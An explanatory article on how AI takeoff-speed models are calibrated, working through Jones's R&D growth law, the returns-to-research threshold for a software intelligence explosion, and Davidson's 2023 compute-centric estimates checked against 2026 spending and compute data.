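# Calibrating AI takeoff speed models from investment and R&D returns data

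## What a takeoff model is and which numbers it needs

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from being economically useful to being able to do nearly all cognitive work. Takeoff speed is the time AI takes to get from a stated lower level of capability to a stated higher one. A takeoff model is a set of equations, mostly from growth economics, for calculating that time from assumptions about spending, computer chips and research staff.

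No AI takeoff has been observed, so researchers can't fit a model to past ones. They can measure factors that would drive one, such as how fast AI companies raise their spending and how much algorithms improve with each year of work. They then calibrate the model, which means choosing its parameters so that it matches those data or outside estimates.

The difficult parameters describe a feedback loop in which better AI does some of the work of AI research, and the extra research effort produces better AI. A takeoff model that omits this automation feedback is little more than trend extrapolation. Once the feedback is included, small changes to one or two exponents can determine whether progress keeps accelerating or slows to a halt.

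The idea of the loop predates the equations. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1959 that people could set a good enough machine to designing a better one, according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025). In 1965 he wrote that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, turned this into an economic question in 2013 by asking about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much new cognitive labour results from using cognitive labour to build better minds. In the 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that the world economy would probably accelerate for some years before the most dramatic changes, and he proposed a test based on world output. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), written for the grantmaker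 Open Philanthropy, was the first detailed attempt to put numbers on the whole process.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Takeoff speed describes how quickly AI moves from one capability level to a higher one, and Davidson says he knows of no very principled way to choose the two levels. He starts the clock when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and stops it when AI could take over all of them, and he calls the 20% fairly arbitrary. A few one-off successes such as automated driving could be enough to reach a starting point of 5%, while with a starting point of 50%, AI might already be transforming the world before the measured period began.

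In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff from human-level AI, roughly where Davidson's measure ends, to AI that far surpasses people. Davidson's best guess for this later period is less than a year, much shorter than his estimate for the earlier period, which starts at 20%. Two people who both expect "a one-year takeoff" may therefore expect very different futures if they define takeoff differently.

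Takeoff speed is easier to measure using economic output. One could count the years it takes GDP growth to rise from 5% a year, at which an economy doubles in about 14 years, to 30%, at which it doubles in under three. Christiano calls takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first completes one within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of 19% a year, several times faster than the world economy has ever grown, so "slow" is relative. The drawback of using GDP, as Davidson points out, is that AI could improve explosively while bottlenecks keep GDP flat or delay its response.

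Other authors measure how many years of ordinary progress happen in a short time. Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, whose 2025 analysis Shah and colleagues cite, put the chance that AI brings at least a century of technological progress within a decade at more than 50%. This measure depends on the pace one assumes is ordinary. If software efficiency rises 27-fold in one year, that is three years of progress for someone who believes it used to triple every year, but less than a year and a half for someone who believes it used to rise tenfold.

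### Effective compute

Whichever clock a model uses, some quantity inside it has to drive capability upward. In most takeoff models that quantity is effective compute. Developers count the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. But a FLOP goes further with better algorithms: in Davidson's example, one FLOP with the software of 2025 may be worth ten with the software of 2020. Software efficiency, written A, is this multiplier relative to a base year. The effective compute of a training run is then

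effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent.

The three terms multiply, so their growth rates add when measured in log points (changes in the natural logarithm). A doubling is 0.69 log points and a tripling is 1.10. In a made-up example, software efficiency doubles every year (0.69), FLOP per dollar doubles every two years (0.35 a year) and spending triples every year (1.10), so effective compute grows by 2.14 log points a year, or about 8.5-fold. If the higher capability level needs a thousand times the effective compute of the lower one, the distance between them is 6.9 log points and takeoff lasts a little over three years.

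That division of distance by speed is the basis of a compute-centric takeoff model. The model rests on a strong assumption, which Davidson lists among the limitations of his framework, that some amount of compute, however large, would have been enough to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms. Every later insight is then treated as a saving of compute. The model therefore leaves out any insight that no amount of compute could have replaced, and it doesn't include training data as a separate input.

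The three growth rates also have different causes. Spending grows when investors put in more money, and it can't grow faster than the economy forever. Chips and software improve through research, so the model needs a rule for how research turns into progress.

### The law of motion

The usual rule is thirty years old and had nothing to do with AI. The economist Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed it as a repair to an earlier model by Paul Romer, in which twice as many researchers meant twice the growth rate. Industrialised countries had greatly increased their research effort, and their growth rates had not followed. Jones's version, in the notation that takeoff models can share, is

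dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β).

The left side is how fast the technology improves. Jones used A for the productivity of a whole economy, but in a takeoff model it is usually software efficiency. R is research effort, the combined input of human researchers, AI labour and compute for experiments. The constant δ only sets the units and the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster research progresses when more of it is done at the same time. Doubling the effort doubles the speed if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ = 0.5, because teams duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results.

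The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology advances. Dividing both sides by A makes this easier to see, since the left side becomes the growth rate g_A:

g_A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β).

At β = 0, a fixed research effort produces the same percentage growth however advanced the technology is. Romer's model is this case with λ = 1. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth from the same effort.

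*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known evidence that β is above zero. It compares research effort with results across industries, products and firms, and finds that effort rose substantially while progress per unit of effort fell sharply. The standard example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, which now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the equation, g_A held roughly steady while R^λ rose, so A^(−β) must have fallen.

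The pattern in chips is hard to dispute, but the evidence behind estimates of the exponents for the whole economy is weaker. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested whether the standard measure of research input helps explain US productivity, and could not reject the hypothesis that it has no influence. This result reflects noise in the data more than the effect of research. They also quote Bloom and his co-authors, who needed a research series that matched each output when selecting their cases and often found none. The falling price of light would have been a good case, but generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed to it, and it was unclear which research to count.

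### Getting r from two growth rates

The law has three unknowns, δ, λ and β. Erdil and colleagues show that estimating all three requires knowing A on at least four dates, and the research effort between them, even with noiseless data. For many fields of software, little more than a starting value and an end value is available. Modellers therefore often estimate only the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research and written r, which they can calculate from two average growth rates.

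The derivation takes a few lines. Start from g_A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β) and take logarithms:

ln g_A = ln δ + λ · ln R − β · ln A.

Now ask how each side changes over time. The constant δ drops out. The rate of change of ln R is the growth rate of research effort, g_R, and the rate of change of ln A is g_A. This leaves

rate of change of ln g_A = λ · g_R − β · g_A.

On a balanced growth path, meaning a period in which effort and technology each grow at a constant rate, g_A does not change, so the left side is zero. Then β · g_A = λ · g_R, and

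r = λ/β = g_A / g_R.

Suppose research effort doubles every 18 months and software efficiency doubles every 12. The growth rates are then 0.46 and 0.69 log points a year, and r is 1.5, which means each doubling of research effort goes with one and a half doublings of software efficiency.

In the chip example, the number of researchers grew 18-fold, which is 4.2 doublings. If chip density doubled every two years for forty years, it doubled 20 times, so r is roughly 5. Ideas for better chips did get harder to find, but each doubling of research effort still produced almost five doublings of density. A positive β alone therefore doesn't show whether r is large or small.

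The same formula, written as g_A = r · g_R, gives the result the 1995 paper is known for, that technology can grow steadily only while research effort keeps growing. With human researchers alone, effort can't outgrow the population forever, so long-run growth in Jones's model depends on population growth. AI matters so much here because a company can enlarge the population of AI researchers by buying chips or writing better software.

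The shortcut is inaccurate when growth is not balanced, and the equation before the last step gives the direction of the error. If technological growth is speeding up, λ · g_R exceeds β · g_A and the ratio is below the true r. If growth is slowing, the ratio is too high. Erdil and colleagues show that the ratio still works well when growth is unbalanced if effort has been rising and λ is large, but they warn that it can differ from more careful estimates by a factor of three or more.

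The estimate of r also depends on what counts as research effort. For chess software, one could count the people who work on leading chess engines, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in R means a lower r for the same progress.

### Switching the feedback on

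So far R has come from outside the model, from companies that hire people and buy machines. Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to A. Shah and colleagues make this substitution, R = c · A with c standing for the stock of compute, and the law of motion becomes

g_A = δ · (c·A)^λ · A^(−β) = δ · c^λ · A^(λ−β).

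The growth rate now varies as A^(λ−β). If r > 1, meaning λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as the technology improves. If r < 1, growth slows down. If r = 1, the two effects cancel and growth stays exponential.

Doubling software efficiency doubles research effort, and doubling research effort produces r further doublings of software efficiency. If r is above the threshold of 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last. Davidson calls this outcome a "software-only singularity", and others prefer "software intelligence explosion". People who debate it online tend to call it "foom" and the opposite outcome "fizzle".

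Suppose λ is 0.75 and β is 0.5, so that r is 1.5, and software efficiency starts out growing at 0.69 log points a year. The first doubling takes eleven months and each later one takes 16% less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into 5.8 years. No real technology doubles infinitely many times, so some limit outside the equation must stop the growth. If λ is instead 0.4, r is 0.8. The first doubling then takes a little over a year and each later one takes 7% longer than the last, so the tenth takes almost two years. Progress continues indefinitely in this case, but it falls further and further behind an exponential trend.

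The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. If λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, r is again 1.5, but λ − β is only 0.1 instead of 0.25, and from the same starting speed the infinite doublings take 14.4 years instead of 5.8. Two growth rates are enough to calibrate r, but not λ − β. A model that reports a number of years therefore also needs λ or β, which the modeller usually has to get from another source.

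By this algebra, machines that can design better machines do not guarantee an explosion, although Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection to Good, arguing that diminishing returns or a bottleneck can weaken the feedback loop. Full automation of research closes that loop, but an explosion still requires r to be above 1.

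The threshold of 1 applies to a loop in which compute is fixed and AI labour is the only research input. Shah and colleagues note that these two simplifications bias the model in opposite directions. Leaving out experiments, which research also needs and which use a lot of compute, makes the model too optimistic about growth, while holding compute fixed makes it too cautious because the stock of chips also grows in reality.

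Loops that run through the economy have different thresholds. Erdil and colleagues analyze one in which better technology raises output, output pays for more capital, and capital serves as the research input. Growth then explodes when r + α exceeds 1, where α is the elasticity of output with respect to capital (the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%). If α were 0.3, r would only need to exceed 0.7.

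### When AI can do only some of the work

Setting R proportional to A also assumes that AI does every part of research equally well. Suppose research consists of two tasks, writing code and running experiments, which count equally at the start. If AI speeds up only the coding, the rise in research effort depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one task can replace the other. When σ is near 0, the tasks are needed in fixed proportion, like left and right shoes, so the scarcer one limits research effort. When σ is very high, more code can make up for missing experiments almost without loss.

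The table shows how total research effort changes when coding becomes ten or a thousand times as productive and experiments stay the same. It uses the standard formula for combining inputs with a constant σ. The last column assumes that coding productivity rises in proportion to software efficiency, and gives the r required for the loop to accelerate when coding is ten times as productive.

| σ | Research effort, coding ×10 | Research effort, coding ×1,000 | r needed at ×10 |
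|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | no value is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 11 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 1.3 |
| very high | 5.5 | 500 | 1.1 |

The last column follows from the same algebra as before. If a 1% rise in software efficiency raises research effort by s% rather than 1%, the growth rate varies as A^(λs−β), and growth accelerates only when r is greater than 1/s. In this example s starts at one half, so r must initially exceed 2 whatever σ is. If σ is below 1, s then shrinks as coding gets cheaper, and the required r rises until no plausible value is high enough. If σ is above 1, s grows toward 1 and the required r falls.

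Cunningham and colleagues use a formula of the σ = 0.5 kind for a related problem, in which a training process's total compute is the sum of what two algorithms use, and AI helps improve only one of them. Overall efficiency can rise rapidly until the other algorithm uses nearly all the compute, and then the gains stall. They call this a growth spurt. At the time, its early phase could look like the beginning of an explosion.

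This makes σ hard to calibrate. When coding is ten times as productive, research effort is about 2.4 times as large at σ = 2 as at σ = 0.5, and ordinary measurement error could hide much of that gap. The ratio rises to more than 130 when coding is a thousand times as productive. Data from a period of modest speed-ups therefore provide little information about the value of σ on which the later part of a takeoff depends.

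## Davidson's 2023 model without automation: investment alone

Davidson's first calculation leaves out the feedback from automation. He imagines that companies keep training better AI but use it only for demonstrations, so human researchers and human investors produce all the progress. The calculation therefore doesn't depend on σ or on whether r exceeds 1. Dividing distance by speed gives a takeoff of about eight years.

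The division is easy, but its inputs are uncertain. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the long document behind his summary, Davidson calls his investment figures "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data". More than three years of actual spending now provide a check on most of them.

### A distance of four orders of magnitude

The effective compute gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), a factor of 10,000, and he considers anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. In his central scenario, using 2020 algorithms, it takes 10^32 FLOP to train AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and 10^36 FLOP to train AI that can do all of them.

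Nobody had trained either system when Davidson wrote, so he had to rely on indirect evidence. The largest training run of 2022 used about 3×10^24 FLOP, 11.5 OOMs below 10^36, and the gap can't be wider than that. (The summary gives this limit as 7.5, apparently by mistake.) Davidson also judged that even a 300-fold scale-up of the AI of the time, to about 10^27 FLOP, would not have been enough for 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to 9 OOMs. The table lists the rest of his evidence and the weight he gave each item.

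| Evidence | Suggested gap (OOMs) | Weight, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for full automation | upper limit only | 5 |
| Weakness of the AI of 2022 | lowers the upper limit | 3 |
| Compute needed in different domains | about 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Improvement with scale within one domain | about 5 | 3 |
| Length of the tasks used in training | more than 5 | 2 |
| Brain size across species | about 3, possibly 1 | 2 |
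| Brain size among humans | 2 to 3, possibly 0.5 | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating part of a job | smaller | 4 |

The estimates near 5 come mostly from language models. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size would take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them. Lukas Finnveden had extrapolated GPT scores on a set of benchmarks, and in his linear extrapolation the first benchmark passes 90% about 4 OOMs of compute before the last. Davidson subtracted some of that because training methods had improved, then added 2 OOMs because paid work is more varied than benchmarks.

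The lower estimates come from studies of brain volume and test scores, which suggested to Davidson that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is 24 successive increases of 10%, so it would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to one of 155. If a tenfold larger model needs a hundred times the training compute, the gap is 2 OOMs. But Davidson points out that AI's abilities are far less even than a person's. A pocket calculator, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. Uneven abilities let fairly weak AI take over some tasks early, which widens the gap.

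Office work gives a reason to narrow the gap again. Suppose an AI can write a presentation, but only from a plan in a particular format. Somebody has to produce that plan, so the firm may not use the AI until it can do the whole job. If most jobs are like this, AI won't readily do 20% of tasks until it is close to doing nearly all of them.

So 4 OOMs is a compromise between comparisons of AI systems, which suggest about 5, and comparisons of brains, which suggest 2 or 3. The AI comparisons seem the better guide because they allow for uneven abilities, though they rely heavily on one person's impression of how much better GPT-3 was than GPT-2. The estimate also depends on how difficult full automation is. Davidson would guess 2 to 3 OOMs if full automation took only 10^30 FLOP, and 5 to 6 if it took 10^38 or more.

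### The "wake-up" and the supply of chips

To estimate takeoff speed, Davidson has to forecast investment. He believed that AI well short of full automation could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to world output, while companies were investing only tens of billions in AI. He assumes that governments and large companies will at some point notice this gap, an event he calls the "wake-up". Spending on chips and research then grows faster until it reaches a ceiling. In his full simulation, the wake-up happens when AI can readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks. He measures takeoff from 20%, so the wake-up comes first.

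The model switches from one set of growth rates to another, and no investor in it weighs costs against returns. Davidson calls the assumptions "hacky". He bases the new rates on those that industries have reached in the past when money was plentiful.

For chips, Davidson asks how fast the world could expand production if buyers would pay almost anything. The revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had grown by 0.14 log points a year over a decade and by 0.29 over its latest two years. Countries in the Second World War mostly raised munitions output by 0.20 to 0.45 a year. A chip factory takes two to five years to build, so if the number of factories could double in that time, output would grow by 0.14 to 0.35 a year. Davidson discounts each figure for its differences from AI chips, averages the three, and gets 0.22, a doubling about every three years. He would be surprised by a rate below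 0.10 or above 0.40. The estimate is meant to measure the number of chips, so higher prices for the same chips don't count as growth.

The largest training run can grow faster than chip production for a while, because one company can take a bigger share of the world's chips. Davidson caps a single run at 10% of the computing the world could do in a year, for example 30% of all chips for four months. In 2022 the largest run was 3 to 4 OOMs below this cap. He expected training budgets to grow about 400-fold by 2030 and the world's computing power only about fivefold, which would leave the largest run 1 to 2 OOMs below the cap, and he uses 1 OOM in his calculation.

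How fast the share rises is less clear, because the summary gives two inconsistent rates. It lists growth as "~3X per year (growth rate of 72%)", but Davidson's growth rates are in log points, and 0.72 log points is only about a doubling. Both values have a source in the full report, where he first guesses that the share rises tenfold every two years or so, or roughly threefold each year, and then lists 0.75 among his central estimates.

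### Returns to hardware research

Chips also get better, and for this Davidson uses the law of motion. He assumes λ = 1, meaning that researchers don't duplicate one another's work. Write S for cumulative research effort, the sum of R over all past years. Integrating dA/dt = δ·R·A^(1−β) then gives, apart from a starting value that soon stops mattering,

A = constant × S^(1/β), and therefore g_A = r · g_S.

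With λ = 1, r is simply 1/β, and growth doesn't have to be balanced for the formula to hold.

Davidson measures A as FLOP per dollar. He measures S as inflation-adjusted spending on semiconductor research, using data from Bloom and colleagues extended past 2015. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives r for each period.

| Period | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative R&D spending | r |
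|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| Both together, 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| Graphics chips only, 2006–2022 | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

If the law held exactly, r would be the same in every row. Slower growth in research spending explains only part of the slowdown in chip progress after 2008, so returns seem to have worsened as well. Davidson uses 5.2, the value for graphics chips, which companies use to train AI. Duplicated work would not change this estimate much, because on a steady trend the data determine only the ratio λ/β.

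Here too, the result depends on which research is counted. Davidson uses all semiconductor R&D, about $70 billion to $80 billion a year. Spending on AI chips alone was perhaps a few billion and probably growing faster, while all computing and electronics research would come to around $400 billion. He suspects the narrow count is more relevant over a few years, when designers can adapt existing chips to AI, and the broad one over decades.

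Next, Davidson needs to forecast how fast research spending will grow after the wake-up. One precedent is US federal R&D after the Second World War, when defence research grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962 and civilian research by 17% from 1950 to 1966. Space research grew by 36%, from a small base. Among companies with booming demand, R&D grew by 17% a year from 2016 to 2021 at ASML, which makes the machines that print chips, and by 19% at the chip designer NVIDIA, but by only 4% to 5% at TSMC. Davidson chooses 17%, compared with a recent rate of about 5% for the whole industry.

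With r = 5.2, research spending growing at 17% should eventually make FLOP per dollar grow by 0.88 log points a year, a doubling every nine months or so. This takes time because the 17% applies to annual spending, while the formula uses cumulative spending. If annual spending has long grown at 5%, past spending adds up to 20 times the current year's budget, so one larger budget hardly changes the total. On these numbers, cumulative spending grows at 5% when the wake-up comes, 7.7% four years later, 10.5% after eight years and still less than 16% after 20 years. Davidson therefore has FLOP per dollar grow at its old pace at first, 0.23 log points a year or a doubling every three years, and then speed up gradually.

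He worried that this was too cautious because spending might jump at the wake-up, perhaps more than doubling at once, which would shorten the lag. But he also doubted that chip research could use so much money productively.

### Returns to software research

The software estimate uses the same formula with much worse data. Davidson measures research effort with Tamay Besiroglu's counts of people publishing in three branches of machine learning, adjusted for salaries in each country. Effort grew by 20% a year in computer vision, 36% in language processing and 42% in work on graphs. He measures results with an OpenAI study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to reach a fixed score halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2020, so efficiency grew by 0.52 log points a year. Dividing 0.52 by the 0.20 for computer vision gives r of about 2.5.

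Davidson then halves his estimate of r from 2.5 to 1.25. He follows Ajeya Cotra, whose earlier forecast estimated the compute needed for human-level AI by analogy with brains. Cotra argued that researchers get quick feedback on an image benchmark and would improve more slowly at something nobody has done before. She assumed that software efficiency doubles every two to three years, and Davidson takes 2.5 years as his central figure. He expects software research spending to grow by 25% a year after the wake-up, so software efficiency grows by 1.25 × 0.25 = 0.31 log points a year. The lag matters little here because spending was already growing at about 20% a year.

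The halving is a judgement with no measurement behind it. Davidson notes that some algorithmic advances save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, which would be a reason to adjust upward. In the same summary's discussion of what happens after full automation, he writes that AI software is already doubling roughly once a year. His uncertainty range for r is 0.8 to 5. In 2023, the evidence he had was this ratio of two rough growth rates. Later studies measured software returns with more careful statistics.

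### Eight years, or twelve

At the wake-up, leaving the training share aside, the growth rates add up to

0.22 (chips) + 0.23 (FLOP per dollar) + 0.31 (software) = 0.76 log points a year.

An OOM is 2.30 log points, so effective compute grows by 0.33 OOMs a year. This rate rises as the extra hardware research takes effect, and averages about 0.4 over the whole period. Meanwhile, the rising training share supplies 1 of the 4 OOMs in roughly the first three years. At 0.4 OOMs a year, the other 3 take 7.5 years, which Davidson rounds to eight.

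The confusion over the training share's growth rate barely affects this result. The share grows by its full 1 OOM in about two years if it triples annually and about three if it doubles, both well within the eight years. The rate would matter more if the gap were small. Investment crosses a 1 OOM gap in about 1.6 years at the lower rate and 1.2 years at the higher.

The size of the gap matters far more. A gap of 2 OOMs takes two to three years, because the rising share covers half of it. A gap of 8 OOMs takes around 15 years, even if hardware research keeps speeding up progress. Software returns matter next most. With the unhalved r of 2.5, the eight years become a little under six, and Davidson's full range of 0.8 to 5 gives from just under four years to a little over eight.

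His full simulation, the Full Takeoff Model, gives a slower takeoff of about 12 years with best-guess inputs and the automation feedback switched off. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that, at each time step, capital, labour and effective compute go into separate equations for goods and services, hardware research and software research. The results determine the capital, effective compute and level of automation at the next step, while labour follows a path set outside the model. This structure adds several delays that the simple sum leaves out.

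Each year's chips join a stock built up over earlier years, so when chip production starts growing faster, the stock's growth rate catches up only after a delay, as it does for cumulative research spending. The simple sum leaves out this delay and treats the world's computing power as if it grew at the same rate as annual chip production. New designs can also take time to reach the factories. Duplicated research doesn't change r, but it lengthens the wait before extra research money produces better chips. Finally, the simulation lowers r as hardware and software approach their physical limits. If a technology starts 6 OOMs from its limit with r = 2, r falls to 1 by the halfway point.

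Twelve years for 4 OOMs is an average of 0.33 OOMs a year, which is the simple sum's starting speed before the rising share is included. The exact figure is uncertain, since a table in the full report gives 14.0 years for tasks in the general economy and 12.5 for tasks in AI research in the same scenario, also without automation. With investment alone and the same training requirement, the 14.0 years become 0.9 when Davidson sets the other inputs to their aggressive values and 46.5 when he sets them to their conservative values. He considered both sets of values defensible. Adding the feedback makes takeoff about 2.5 times faster.

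### The guesses against the record

Spending took off sooner than the model's trigger would suggest. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Its dashboard *Trends in AI* (2026) and its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) give growth rates for most of the quantities in Davidson's sum. The table converts these rates to log points.

| Quantity | Davidson's guess at the wake-up | Observed by 2026 |
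|---|---|---|
| Spending on chips | 0.22 | 0.53 (capital spending of the largest cloud companies, up 70% a year) |
| FLOP per dollar | 0.23, rising slowly | 0.40 (up 49% a year since 2023) |
| Computing power of new chips | 0.45 | 0.92 (up 2.5-fold a year since 2024) |
| Compute in the largest training runs | 1.17 | 1.61 (up fivefold a year since 2020) |
| Software efficiency | 0.31 | no comparable figure |

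The observed rates are consistent with each other, since the growth rates of spending and FLOP per dollar add up to 0.93, almost exactly the growth rate of computing power sold. Every observed rate is higher than Davidson's guess, even though his guesses describe a world where people are already trying as hard as they can.

Some of the difference comes from what the figures count. Davidson meant all advanced chips at constant prices. Epoch AI counts AI chips, whose makers can expand by taking factory space from other products, and capital spending also includes buildings. The price of renting a graphics chip also rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Even so, 0.53 is well above the 0.40 that would have surprised Davidson, and these differences probably don't explain the whole gap.

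The evidence on hardware is less clear, because the 49% a year covers a short and uneven period. Epoch AI found almost no improvement until mid-2024, then a doubling as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The longer-run rate is about 30% a year (0.26 log points), close to Davidson's starting rate, so it is too early to conclude that returns to chip research have improved.

Davidson's worry about a sudden jump looks well founded, at least for sales. In 2023, NVIDIA's AI-related revenue more than quadrupled and the computing power of chips sold grew roughly sixfold. Revenue growth then settled at about 70% a year. A model that only switches from one steady growth rate to another can't reproduce this jump. But Davidson was thinking of research budgets, and the jump in chip sales doesn't show that research spending rose as much.

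Training compute also grew faster than Davidson forecast, but by a smaller margin. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 FLOP, some 170 times the 3×10^24 that Davidson gave for 2022. Training compute grew fivefold a year, or 1.61 log points. Davidson's sum gives 1.17 if the training share doubles each year and 1.55 if it triples. He seems not to have used the tripling version of his guess, which came close to the actual growth. Data on the largest recent runs are thin because companies have disclosed little about them since early 2025.

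Davidson's assumption that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years is the least certain of his growth rates, and the one the spending boom has provided the least evidence about. Epoch AI's dashboard has a capability index. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, it rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. But capability rises with more compute as well as with better algorithms, so the index can't confirm or refute Davidson's rate.

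The room for a larger training share has shrunk, as he expected. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 16 million NVIDIA H100s. Each H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so together they could do about 5×10^29 FLOP in a year. Davidson's ceiling is a tenth of that, which is 100 times the largest known training run. This leaves 2 OOMs of room, compared with 3 to 4 in 2022. If companies use up this room before AI can do 20% of tasks, they can't use it to speed up takeoff afterwards, so an early spending boom brings AI forward but makes a sudden takeoff less likely.

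Whole companies are approaching the same limit. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including research, training and serving customers. Its compute was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock was tripling. If the top two developers started with a combined 20% and grew at that same rate relative to the world, they would have about 80% within five years.

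If training compute kept growing fivefold a year and software efficiency grew at Davidson's rate of 0.31, effective compute would rise by 1.92 log points, or 0.83 OOMs, a year. It would cross his 4 OOMs in just under five years without automation, but this growth would be hard to fund. AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Five more years of 70% growth would take it past 10%, the cap on chip spending in Davidson's simulation. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have absorbed most of the available chips, fourfold annual growth in their compute would require capital spending to more than double every year. It concludes that this would be feasible only if AI had begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically.

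## Davidson's 2023 model with automation feedback

Adding automation feedback to Davidson's Full Takeoff Model shortens takeoff from about 12 years to about 5. The rules for human investment stay the same, but AI now does part of the work in software research, chip research and the wider economy. Progress in each raises the effective compute of later training runs.

### From a training run to a share of tasks

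In the model, the effective compute of the largest training run determines which tasks AI can do. Davidson sets the requirement at 10^32 FLOP for 20% of tasks and 10^36 FLOP for artificial general intelligence (AGI). He uses AGI to mean AI that can do all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He fills in the levels between these two with a method he calls "pretty hacky" in the *Takeoff speeds report*.

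AI can automate a task only if there is also enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. This second condition rarely delays automation, because training an AI takes far more computing than running it. If the 10^36 FLOP run takes four months, or about 10^7 seconds, the chips perform the equivalent of 10^29 FLOP a second. If one AGI needs 10^16 FLOP a second, the same chips can run 10 trillion of them once training ends.

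Davidson also assumes that AI research is somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. By the time AI can do 20% of all cognitive tasks, it may already do 40% of AI research tasks. In that case, AI progress is already faster than normal when takeoff officially begins.

### What a share of the tasks is worth

Suppose AI takes over a share x of the tasks in a field, and the people who did them move to the rest. Each remaining task then gets 1/(1−x) times as much human labour. If AI matches this higher output on its tasks, the whole field produces 1/(1−x) times as much as before. Davidson treats this as the minimum gain, because people would not hand a task to AI if it produced less than they would.

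AI will usually produce far more than the minimum, since extra copies are cheap. How much that helps depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Davidson writes it in terms of another parameter, ρ = 1 − 1/σ, and his best guess of −0.5 for ρ means that σ is 2/3. Tasks can then stand in for one another only to a limited extent. If a is output on each automated task and h is output on each human one, total output is

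Y = [x · a^ρ + (1−x) · h^ρ]^(1/ρ).

With ρ at −0.5, the first term shrinks towards zero as AI output grows. What remains is (1−x)^(−2) · h. Since h has risen to 1/(1−x), the upper limit is

Y = 1/(1−x)^3.

One of the three factors comes from people moving to other tasks, and the other two from an unlimited supply of automated work.

| Share of tasks automated | Minimum gain in output | Maximum gain in output |
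|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 1.95-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

With 50% of tasks automated, the formula gives a 4.6-fold gain when AI does ten times as much on each of its tasks as people do on each of theirs, and a 6.6-fold gain when it does a hundred times as much. Further copies add little because the tasks people still do limit the total gain, so automating the next few tasks is worth more than running more AI on those already automated.

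Davidson's guesses for the start of takeoff are near the bottom of these ranges. In his post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he expects AI research to go about 1.3 times as fast if AI has automated 20% of its cognitive tasks, and 1.8 times as fast if AI has automated 40%. The formula gives a range of 1.7 to 4.6 for the 40% case. He puts the chance of a speedup below 1.3 at about 15% and above 1.8 at about 30%.

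### One time step of the simulation

At each time step, the simulation uses the effective compute of the largest training run to determine the share of tasks AI can do, then calculates progress in three areas.

In software research, the human workforce grows by 25% a year after the wake-up, the point at which investors recognise AI's potential. AI labour runs on a share of the world's computing power that rises quickly to a cap of 10% to 20%. The effects of hiring and automation multiply, so if each doubles research effort, together they quadruple it. Part of the work is always running experiments, which in the model depend on the physical stock of compute. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, but in the model they don't increase the compute available for experiments.

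Hardware research works in much the same way, except that laboratories and machines replace experimental compute. Davidson's best guess is that these laboratories and machines account for 30% of the work. Better chip designs also take effect only gradually, as factories make new chips, whereas a new algorithm can run on every existing chip immediately.

The third calculation is for GDP, with physical capital contributing about half of output and people and AI the rest. When GDP growth rises, growth in spending on training runs rises by the same number of percentage points, so a rise in GDP growth from 3% to 7% adds four points to spending growth. The step ends with new values for software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and spending, which the next step uses to calculate a larger training run.

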